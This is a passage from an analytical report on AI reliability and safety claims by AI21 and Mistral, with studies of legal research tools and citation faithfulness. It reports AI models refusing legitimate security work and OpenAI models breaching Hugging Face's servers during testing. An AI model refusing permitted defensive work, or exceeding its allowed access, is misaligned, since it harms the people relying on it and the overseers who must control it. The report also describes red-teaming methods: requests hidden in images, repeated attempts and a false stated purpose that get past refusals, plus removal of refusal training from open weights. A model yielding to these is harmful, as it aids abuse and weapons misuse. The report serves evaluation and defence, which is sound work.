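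The release contains no error rate or comparison with another system. Muhlgay and colleagues were much more careful, warning that automatic tests of factuality may not be enough in sensitive settings and that people should evaluate the system too.

Restricting a model to a customer's files prevents errors caused by facts from training that do not apply to that company. If the restriction works, a question about parental leave will not get an answer based on another firm's policy. But the files may still be out of date, as in the €60 travel policy described earlier, or the model may misread the right page. AI21 also advertised that customers could upload hundreds of millions of documents with no context window, meaning no limit on how much text the system takes in. No language model of 2023 could read that much for each question, so the product must have searched the files first, and any search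 can miss the relevant document.

AI21's release does not cover what the system does when the files contain no answer. Declining is the only response consistent with the company's promise, but then someone on the staff has to deal with the question, or the customer gives up.

Suppose that a company's assistant gets 1,000 questions and that each refusal costs €4 in staff time. The developer can set how confident the system must be before it answers. These numbers are invented:

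| Setting | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Total cost if a wrong answer costs €5 | If €20 | If €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 880 | 120 | 0 | €600 | €2,400 | €12,000 |
| Cautious | 830 | 40 | 130 | €720 | €1,320 | €4,520 |
| Strict | 650 | 8 | 342 | €1,408 | €1,528 | €2,168 |

Each setting is the cheapest for one of the three prices. When mistakes are cheap, the company should let the system guess. When a mistake costs €100, it should accept that the system will turn away a third of all questions. The rule behind this is short. If p is the chance that an answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a refusal, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so the system should answer only when

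p > 1 − R/W

With R at €4, the required confidence is 20% when a mistake costs €5, 80% when it costs €20 and 96% when it costs €100. It stays below 100% for any finite cost. Promising to return only fully accurate answers means treating every mistake as infinitely costly, and the only sure way to keep that promise is to refuse every question. That would cost this company €4,000, far more than the best setting at any of the three mistake costs.

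The rule also works only if p is reliable. A system that is 95% confident but right 80% of the time will answer many questions it should have declined, and FACTOR's results give some reason to doubt a model's own probabilities.

In the Globes interview *Yoav Shoham*, AI21's co-chief executive argued that a business that is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". The cautious setting in the table comes close to that 5%, with 40 of its 870 answers wrong, or 4.6%. The strict setting is wrong in 1.2% of its answers. Only the strict setting would meet Shoham's standard, but it declines 342 questions in 1,000, and many customers would find such an assistant hardly worth paying for. A vendor that wants both few errors and few refusals has to improve the underlying system, which AI21 attempted with its later products.

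### Jamba and long documents

AI21 introduced Jamba, a family of language models, in March 2024. Jamba tackled one weakness of retrieval, that a model sees only the fragments a search returns. Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs* credits AI21's models with low cost, fast output, open weights and long context windows. An August 2024 item in *AI21 Labs*, a collection of stories on the company by the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, describes upgraded versions of Jamba that support Hebrew and Arabic and are intended for businesses with long documents.

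Context limits were tighter when Ram and colleagues ran the In-Context RALM experiments. Every model had a window of 1,024 tokens, of which a retrieved passage could take up to 256. If the passage and text didn't fit, the program cut off the beginning of the text. A model with a long window can process a whole contract, including a definition on page 2 that changes the meaning of a clause on page 60.

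A long context window also makes refusals more informative. If a model has received three excerpts from a contract and replies that they do not mention early termination, the clause may be in another part. The same reply from a model that has received the entire contract is evidence that the contract has no such clause, though not proof, because a model can overlook a clause in its input.

Long inputs require a lot of computation in a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer relates each token to every token before it, so n tokens produce roughly n²/2 pairs. That is about half a million pairs for 1,024 tokens and five billion for 100,000, or nearly 10,000 times the work for about 100 times the text. Jamba combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which read the text in order and update a memory of fixed size, so their work grows only in proportion to the length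 of the text. But a memory of fixed size has to compress the text, and this could lose the exact figure in a clause. That is a good reason to keep some transformer layers, which can still access the original tokens.

A developer who gives up small chunks to avoid search errors does need some other way to point the reader to the right paragraph.

AI21 continued to market this work as improving reliability. At a Calcalist conference in September 2024, Ori Goshen, AI21's other co-chief executive, listed unreliable tools, the high cost of errors and data security among the reasons organisations struggle to adopt AI. He presented the new Jamba as an answer to these problems.

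### Maestro: choosing how much reliability to buy

In 2025, AI21 launched Maestro, software for running AI agents. Small error rates add up over an agent's steps, as they do over the claims in a long answer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

Someone building an agent can use a large or small model, add a search tool, let the agent try several times, or have another model check its work. Each choice changes the price, speed and chance of success, and there are too many combinations to try by hand. According to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, the Maestro software predicts the cost and probability of success of different configurations, then runs simulations to find the best combination of models and tools.

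Take three invented configurations for one task. A small model costs €0.02 per task and succeeds 90% of the time. A larger model with search costs €0.10 and succeeds 96% of the time. The larger model with repeated attempts and a checker costs €0.40 and succeeds 98% of the time. If a failure costs L, the expected total cost of a configuration is

running cost + (1 − probability of success) × L

When a failure costs €1, the small model is cheapest, at €0.12 in total. At €10 per failure, the larger model with search is cheapest, at €0.50, and at €100 per failure, the version with the checker is cheapest, at €2.40.

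This idea of reliability differs from the one AI21 advertised in 2023, and it is far more honest about what language models can do. In its release for Contextual Answers that year, AI21 promised that wrong answers would not occur. Maestro is built on the assumption that some will. It estimates how many and lets the customer decide how much to pay to have fewer.

The method's weak point is the estimate of success. A program can check some results, such as whether an invoice adds up, but somebody has to define success for a research summary. If a language model does the grading, Maestro will find the configuration that model scores highest, even if another would produce better summaries.

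Choosing the best of many configurations also makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose that 50 configurations all have a true success rate of 80%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 100 tasks. Chance alone will spread the measured rates by about four points either way, and the best of the 50 will typically come out near 89%. A customer who believes that number will get nearly twice as many failures as expected. Testing the winner again on new tasks corrects the error. Results from such a retest would be the best evidence for Maestro, but the accounts of AI21's strategy in Calcalist and Globes, another Israeli newspaper, report no measured gain.

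### The cuts of 2026

AI21 began the year looking for a buyer. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* (2026) put its staff at about 200 in January and its revenue at a few tens of millions of dollars. Calcalist reported that a $300 million funding round, widely covered in 2025 as led by Google and Nvidia, never closed. The $636 million total in Orbach's article probably includes that round. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* gives a better figure of about $336 million, which is $300 million less.

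AI21 kept mostly researchers and developers after the May layoffs, which came as talks on a sale to Nebius ended. It also stopped selling its language models. Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* quotes the company as saying that models were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". Globes expected the remaining staff to keep improving the algorithms, while Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* reported that AI21 would stop developing Jamba. Both could be true if AI21 keeps working on models for its own use. Customers who downloaded Jamba's open weights can keep running it but can't count on a successor.

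Shashua's decision to leave may not have been a verdict on AI21, though it looked like one. According to industry sources in Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI*, Shashua never managed the company day to day, and some people barely noticed the chairman's presence. Shashua now concentrates on doubleAI, which is developing a tool that writes code and checks that it works. Code is easier to check than an answer about company policy because a computer can run it.

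In a November interview with Gilad, Shoham and Goshen spoke of their new product, past mistakes and a healthy parting from Shashua.

AI21 had bet on specialised systems for industries that need few hallucinations. Calcalist reports critics who see this as Shashua's habit of trying to educate a market instead of adapting to it. But Cohere makes much the same pitch and has grown quickly, which suggests that businesses will pay for reliability. In May Calcalist gave Cohere's annualised revenue as about $200 million and Mistral's as about $400 million, while estimates for AI21 had stayed below $50 million a year for several years.

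Funding accounts for much of that gap. By Calcalist's figures, Cohere had raised more than $2 billion, at least six times as much as AI21. Cohere therefore earned at most 10 cents of annual revenue per dollar raised, and AI21 at most 15 cents. These figures are rough, and AI21's true number may be well below 15 cents, but they aren't evidence that its products sold much worse relative to the money it raised. AI21 also spread that smaller sum over several lines of business, including Wordtune, a consumer writing assistant that it stopped developing in April 2025. The company blamed part of its trouble raising money on the war in Israel.

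The best evidence on the other side is that Maestro has found buyers. Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026) reported in April that Maestro had been relatively successful, while AI21's language models had failed to break into the market. A month later AI21 announced Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with large international customers, including Nebius. However, Calcalist's sources say Nebius is paying tens of millions mainly to get AI21's engineers, and they expect many of the engineers to move to Nebius's offices. AI21 denies that it has sold the company and calls the deal a commercial partnership. If the sources are right, a good part of the apparent demand for reliable agents is demand for AI21's engineers.

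## Mistral AI: moderation, red-team findings and Large 4

Cohere's citations and AI21's Contextual Answers both depend on the customer's documents. Mistral's software can also answer from a customer's files or the web and cite its sources, but these features are a smaller part of what the company sells. In a post of August 20, 2026, Mistral promised to help customers read and verify information in even the most complex documents, so it evidently sees a market for answers that people can check.

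Mistral introduced Large 4, its largest and most capable model, in October 2026. The announcement is mainly about coding, cybersecurity and customers' control over their AI. Mistral lists "grounding" among the model's strengths, but this refers to visual grounding, which means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, not citing documents.

Mistral therefore only partly fits the reliability framing. Privacy and control are central to its pitch, while accurate, sourced answers are one feature among many. When it writes about model safety, it usually means stopping harmful content and misuse, which is closer to the second meaning of safety. This raises the questions of how well its safeguards against misuse work and what remains of them once anyone can download the model.

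### A moderation policy in plain language

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or add a classifier, a second model that screens messages by scoring how likely each one is to be harmful. The classifier can check users' messages, the main model's answers, or both.

Mistral offers a moderation model. ClosedRouter's *Mistral Moderation*, a third-party catalogue entry, describes it as a multilingual classifier that scores several categories separately, including hate speech, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

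A moderation classifier with fixed categories treats the same text alike in every product, and changing the categories requires retraining. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of text that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers but harmful on a mental-health platform. Shieldstral, released on August 4, 2026, instead takes the policy as part of its input. It is an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

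Each input has three parts. A company that runs a forum for teenage athletes might write this to catch posts that encourage dangerous dieting:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | You moderate a forum for athletes aged 13 to 17. Be strict with borderline posts. |
| Question | Does this post encourage extreme dieting? |
| Content | I ate one apple yesterday and ran my best time ever. You should all try it. |

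The content can also be an image, or a user's message together with the main model's answer. The classifier produces a single token, "yes" or "no", and software turns the probabilities of those two tokens into a score. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, Mistral's technical report, give the formula:

s = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

Here z_yes and z_no are the logarithms of the two probabilities, so the score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the classifier gives a probability of 0.60 to "yes", 0.20 to "no" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The standard cut-off is 0.5, so the forum would remove the post. A company more worried about wrongful removals could set the cut-off at 0.8, and the post would stay up.

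Mistral describes the score as calibrated, as Cohere does with its rerank scores. The main text of the technical report includes no test of calibration, so the forum would do better to choose its cut-off by testing the classifier on its own posts.

Each call to the classifier covers one question. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends a separate query for each policy, so a forum with twenty rules would run the classifier twenty times per post. The forum could instead list all the rules in the instruction and ask once whether the post is unsafe, but the score would no longer show which rule the post broke.

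### How Shieldstral learned to tell policies apart

Public collections of harmful text use different categories and standards. Calvi and colleagues converted the collections into yes-or-no questions, which let them train on all the data together. They used 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.5 million with images and 4.4 million that a language model helped write.

For the generated examples, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one. The classifier then trained on the result paired with a question about each rule. It has to learn, for example, that a text about kidnapping can get a "no" when the question is about physical violence, although the text is plainly unsafe. Without such pairs, it could get many training examples right by answering "yes" to anything unpleasant.

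To see what each stage contributed, Calvi and colleagues tested versions of the classifier on finely divided categories that they had designed separately from the training categories. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking items that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

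| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged final model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

With public data alone, the classifier missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated examples corrected that, but then about a quarter of the content it flagged did not violate the category it was flagged under. The final model merges the parameters of both versions with a small share of a general-purpose model's, much as Cohere merged its specialist models. It has higher precision than either version and nearly all the recall of the version trained with generated examples.

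The language models that produced the training data also wrote the test items for this comparison. The classifier may have learned to recognize violations as those models write them, in which case it will do better on such items than on posts by people trying to get round a rule.

Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3% on another test of unfamiliar policies, which used items from different language models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored 94.1%, and The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives 91.8% for Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5-Safety. Both competitors write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

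Shieldstral and the OpenAI model tied at 84.9% across the standard text tests. Mistral bases its claim to match models nearly seven times Shieldstral's size on this result. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.0%, Nemotron 83.3%, and Meta's LlamaGuard-4, with 12 billion parameters, 69.1%. Size evidently matters less here than how developers train the classifier. On images, alone or with text, Shieldstral scored 83.8% and the next-best model 77.6%.

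Shieldstral's worst results are in some other languages. On RTP-LX, a test of toxic content in 28 languages, it scored 70.3% on prompts, against 86.1% for Nemotron and 83.9% for the OpenAI model. The model card lists twelve supported languages, which do not include Polish, Swedish or Greek. Mistral trained Large 4 on every official language of the European Union, so a Polish bank can buy a model that works in Polish but has less reason to trust Shieldstral to filter Polish text.

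These averages don't show how many false alarms a live product would have. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 94% in a test where half of the messages are harmful. In a product where 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, the same classifier would correctly flag 900 messages and wrongly flag 1,980, and its F1 score would drop to 46%. A company needs to know the share of harmful messages in its own traffic to predict its reviewers' workload.

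According to the model card, Shieldstral is also less reliable on encoded or transliterated text and on very long documents. Encoding a request is a common way to evade a filter, so the weakness on encoded text matters more than it would in most software.

According to Mistral's developer guide, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, customers have to run the classifier themselves because Mistral does not host it. This suits a hospital that wants no outside company to see its messages. It also leaves the operator to decide what counts as harmful and whether to screen anything. Shieldstral can help a company that wants to moderate its product, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install the filter.

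### Enkrypt AI's test of the Pixtral models

In May 2025, more than a year before Shieldstral, Enkrypt AI published the results of red-teaming Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that take images as well as text. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Enkrypt accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform, so it tested the unaltered versions that customers could buy.

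Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt turned each prompt into an image paired with text, because a model trained to refuse a written request may fail to recognise the same request when part of it is in an image. People helped review the answers.

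On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content. Enkrypt calculated that the Pixtral models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child sexual exploitation content, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce weapons content.

The models produced only text. The child-safety prompts covered grooming, blackmail and sexual descriptions of minors. In the one child-safety example that Enkrypt published, both models gave advice on grooming with a note that it was for education and prevention. In the published weapons example, both offered ways to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Enkrypt blacked out most of the text, which was responsible but makes it impossible for readers to judge how useful the advice was. It also does not describe any check of the answers by chemists. Accuracy matters here because a model that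 hallucinates a weapons recipe has failed to refuse but helps the user less than one that gets the chemistry right.

A few responses could change the 60-fold figure much more than the 68%. Enkrypt says the weapons prompts succeeded 90% of the time. If 68% is the average over all 700 prompts, about 59% of the child-safety prompts succeeded. If it is the plain average of the two rates, 46% did. Dividing either rate by 60 gives about 1% for the competing models, or four or five of the 500 prompts. If eight prompts had succeeded against a competitor instead of five, the ratio would have been 37. The competitors would still have done far better, but 60 is only a rough estimate.

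The report is also inconsistent in places. It gives the weapons ratio as 40 on one page and 18 on another, and names two different versions of Claude as the comparison. One passage lists radiological and nuclear material as part of the weapons test, while another lists cybersecurity instead.

Enkrypt AI has a commercial interest in alarming results. The download page for its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) advertises products for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks, and the report recommends similar measures. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, but it does little to explain why two competing models refused nearly all of the prompts that worked on Pixtral.

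Mistral did not dispute the findings when a journalist asked about them. Davies, in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety, would examine the results in detail and was "partnering with Thorn on the topic" of red-teaming. Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and Mistral had made child-safety commitments with it the year before. But Thorn told Davies it was not red-teaming with Mistral at the time, though the two were in discussions.

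Newer Mistral models have improved at refusing plainly worded harmful requests. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small independent study, reports that two models from 2026 refused 93% to 97% of them, but that their refusals were far weaker when the same requests were framed differently.

### The two-stage release of Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026. Customers could use the model on Mistral's servers but could not download it. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got the same model with what Mistral called "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", so that they could red-team it in realistic conditions. Mistral published the weights on October 29.

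The model has a trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time, which reduces the computing it needs. At the preview, Mistral said 49 billion parameters were active. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 52 billion for the released version. Mistral also published a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Most hobbyists don't have access to such a machine, but a company or a criminal group could rent one.

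Between the two dates, Mistral trained the model for three more weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favour the approaches that work. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Nolan reports that Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the same test.

The extra training complicates the case for the staged release. A preview gives outsiders time to find dangerous behaviour while the developer can still withdraw the model. But Mistral was still changing the model during those three weeks, and describes the improvements in coding and defensive cybersecurity as massive. Unless the partners repeated their tests on the final version, some of their findings are about a weaker model.

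Mistral's cybersecurity claims rest largely on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index measures whether a model can find flaws in real software, prove that they exist and repair them without breaking anything else. One of its tests, CyberGym-E2E, uses memory-safety bugs in open-source programs written in C and C++. These are the scores that Mistral published for Large 4 and other open models:

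| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | – |

Large 4 shares first place on CyberGym-E2E but comes third on the full index, behind two Chinese models, so it must do worse than they do on the rest of the index. Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in particular, but Mistral's earlier claim, that the preview led open models from outside China, was more accurate.

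The preview also solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions, which is 37 of them. On the test of reproducing and patching a real vulnerability, it scored 82%, "the highest of any model". Mistral explains that several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero because they refused the task. A score on such a test is roughly

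score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those attempted

A score is almost no evidence of a model's skill if the model attempts almost none of the tasks. Large 4's first place shows that it attempted the work and could do it, both of which defenders need, but not that it is better at security than Opus 5.5.

### What the refusal rate measures

Willingness also raises concerns about misuse. In response, Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models. The preview refused 95%, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. The comparison does not include the two models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

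The requests are the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain harmful requests to a chatbot, such as asking it to write malicious software. AgentHarm consists of harmful agent tasks that take several steps and involve tools.

An average over the three sets can hide a low score on one of them. If Mistral weighted the sets equally, a model that refused everything in the first two and 89.8% of AgentHarm would also get 96.6%. That model would carry out about one in ten of the harmful agent tasks, which are probably the most dangerous of the three sets. Mistral also doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 100 in all, a lead of less than three points over Kimi K3 could easily be chance.

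Attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, a model that accepts 3.4% of requests would accept at least one of 20 attempts about half the time. Attempts are not fully independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, but persistence does work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that testers met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks and got past them with a few repeated attempts.

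Many harmful requests look legitimate. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and so does a criminal. Large 4 does this work readily on the Cyber Index but refuses openly malicious prompts. Both results would be consistent with the model responding to the stated purpose of a request. If it does, an attacker only has to lie about the purpose. Testing this would require pairs of requests with the same technical task but different explanations, which the three public sets do not include.

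Mistral also claims that Large 4 handles defensive tasks "without unnecessary refusals". Its Cyber Index score supports this, but a false-refusal rate for ordinary security work would be better evidence. The vetted partners needed reduced moderation, which suggests that the standard preview interfered with some of their tests, although they may have wanted to see what the model would do for an attacker.

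The average also covers only cybersecurity, not child safety or biological weapons, where the Pixtral models did so badly. Mistral measured it on the model as released, and the percentage could be very different after someone modifies a downloaded copy.

Independent results for the released model's cyber skills have been favourable. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), published the day after the release, reports that revised tests by Artificial Analysis support Mistral's cybersecurity claims but show gaps in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, the security business of the French telecoms company Orange, plans to test the model in depth. Mistral's announcement quotes the consulting firm Booz Allen, which found on an internal benchmark that Large 4 detected about as many vulnerabilities as other leading cyber models. All of this concerns the model's capabilities rather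 than how easily someone can get it to do harm.

### Should anyone be able to download it?

Nolan describes two events in the summer of 2026 that gave defenders good reason to want an open model. In June, a US export control order forced Anthropic to cut customers off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. In July, OpenAI models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

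Mistral's argument for Large 4 is that a closed model may refuse a legitimate request during an attack, or its supplier may cut off access. A security team with its own copy of the weights can set its own rules and keep working. It can also keep details of its unpatched flaws on its own machines. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 to run agents that probe their own applications for ways to break in.

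Critics of open release reply that attackers have the same freedom. AISI acknowledges the benefits of open weights, including private hosting and a model that no supplier can change, but warns that publishing highly capable models creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, add a classifier or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls over copies that other people run. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily by training the model further. Large 4's 96.6% refusal rate therefore offers little lasting protection against someone willing to do that.

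AISI's measurements suggest that the capabilities at stake are serious. In July 2026 it compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. The narrower gap gives defenders less time to use the best closed models to fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI did not test Large 4, and its simulated networks had no human defenders.

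Mistral's two complaints about closed models need different remedies. A supplier can solve the problem of refusals without publishing anything, by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, as Mistral did during the preview. The fear of losing access is harder to address because a hosted model always depends on the host. A supplier could still deliver the weights privately to chosen customers under contract. That would protect a bank or a ministry from a sudden cut-off, though every extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

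Public release mainly helps defenders whom nobody would vet, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software or the only security engineer at a regional hospital. There are many of them, and they protect systems that other people depend on. Vetting them all would be slow, and some would fail for bad reasons, such as where they live. The case for publishing Large 4 depends heavily on how much these defenders gain compared with attackers who would also have failed the vetting.

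Mistral's third place on the Cyber Index helps its case, because Large 4 gives attackers little new if they can already download two models with higher scores. But this defence works only for a model that is behind the best open ones, and Mistral says it wants to lead them. The defence also weakens as more developers use it, because each can point to the others' models while open models become more capable overall.

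A separate complaint is that Mistral publishes too little. When the company released an earlier family of models in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing" because it had published the weights but not the training data. Liesenfeld argued that without documented data, outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model's performance or test its compliance, which matters for a company with duties under the EU's AI Act. Anyone who downloads the weights can run any test on the model, but can't tell from the weights alone whether its training data included the answers to a public benchmark.

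## What experiments show about retrieval and citations

Retrieval and citation are easier for outsiders to test than most of what AI companies promise, because anyone can compare an answer with its sources. Since 2024, researchers have asked commercial research tools legal questions, planted stray phrases in documents to see whether a Cohere model would cite them, and asked models harmful questions with and without retrieved passages. The results support part of the case for grounding but also show its limits.

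### Where a grounded answer can fail

Suppose a system gives a right answer only if the search finds the right passage, the model is faithful to it and the passage is true. Its success rate is then the product of three rates:

P(right) = P(found) × P(faithful, given found) × P(true, given found and faithful)

Suppose the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, the model follows the passage 95% of the time, and the source is correct 98% of the time. All three hold for about 84% of questions (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84). Out of 1,000 questions, the search fails on 100, the model departs from the passage on 45 of the other 900, and 17 of the remaining 855 answers faithfully repeat a mistake in the source. Although each rate is high, 162 questions go wrong, or about one in six.

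In this example, most failures happen during search, before the language model starts writing. Perfect search would raise the success rate to 93%, while perfect faithfulness would raise it only to 88%. A vendor that publishes only a faithfulness rate may therefore be leaving out the larger source of failures.

The calculation assumes that each rate applies to the questions that passed the previous stage. A vendor might instead measure faithfulness by giving the model the right passage for every test question. If the model also tends to misread the questions the search fails on, it will do better than 95% on the questions that reach it, and overall success will be above 84%.

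The formula also assumes that a model can answer correctly only when the search finds a useful passage. A model without one may still answer correctly from its training, which is more likely for a famous court case than for a firm's parental leave policy. And the formula assumes that one passage is enough. If an answer needs three passages and the search finds each one 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time, and the success rate falls to 68%.

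A system that misses the relevant passage can also decline to answer. In Cohere's own test, Command A correctly handled 91% of the questions that its documents could not answer. A system that declined at that rate would decline 91 of the 100 questions whose passage it missed, so it would give 71 wrong answers instead of 162.

### The legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy grounded answers on a large scale. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on three products. They publicly registered their 202 questions before testing, so they could not be accused of picking questions that the tools had already failed.

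Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. Another grader labeled a sample of the responses without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched 85% of the time.

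Magesh and colleagues called a response hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They called a response incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but lacked citations for its key claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
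| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

With 202 questions, chance could move these rates by five to seven points either way. The gap between Westlaw and the other two is too large to be explained by chance. Part of the gap may come from length, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more opportunities for error.

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it answered so few questions, which is why hallucination rates are hard to interpret without refusal rates. Among responses that were either accurate or hallucinated, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21% of the time and the two Thomson Reuters products about 45%.

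All three kinds of failure occurred. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI presented a real case that another judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther. Westlaw found a Supreme Court decision on fraudulent loans but cited it for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, and cited a real case that described the old standard.

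That last error is the hardest for a reader to catch. A lawyer who opens the cited case will find the standard there, much as the answer described it, and can discover that it is outdated only by knowing or looking up what happened later. This is the same kind of error as the outdated €60 travel policy, but here it could lose the lawyer a case.

Some of Westlaw's statements came from overruled cases and carried no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second pass and suppressed those to cases flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers hid the citations that would have shown them a statement relied on an overruled case.

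All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents, which is the study's best evidence for retrieval. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They did this to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, but a model that hedges less will make more false statements. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval, so the size of retrieval's benefit is uncertain.

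The tests ran between March and May 2024, and current products probably make fewer of these mistakes. The vendors have also changed their claims. LexisNexis soon said that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. That can be true in the narrow sense that the cases exist. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a review by Damien Charlotin, who found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. AI21 made its promise to return only fully accurate answers in the same period, in 2023.

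### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

Checking that a source supports a statement doesn't show whether the model used that source to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) studied this question with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter Cohere model trained to give grounded answers.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is stricter than the usual sense of faithfulness, which requires only that an answer agree with its documents. It excludes what they call post-rationalisation, in which a model writes a sentence from its training and then cites a document that happens to agree.

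A finished answer doesn't show whether the model actually used the passage it cites, so researchers tested this with Command R+. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of real search queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different passage, where it had no context and supported nothing. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

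| Where they planted the phrase | Share of altered passages that the model cited |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

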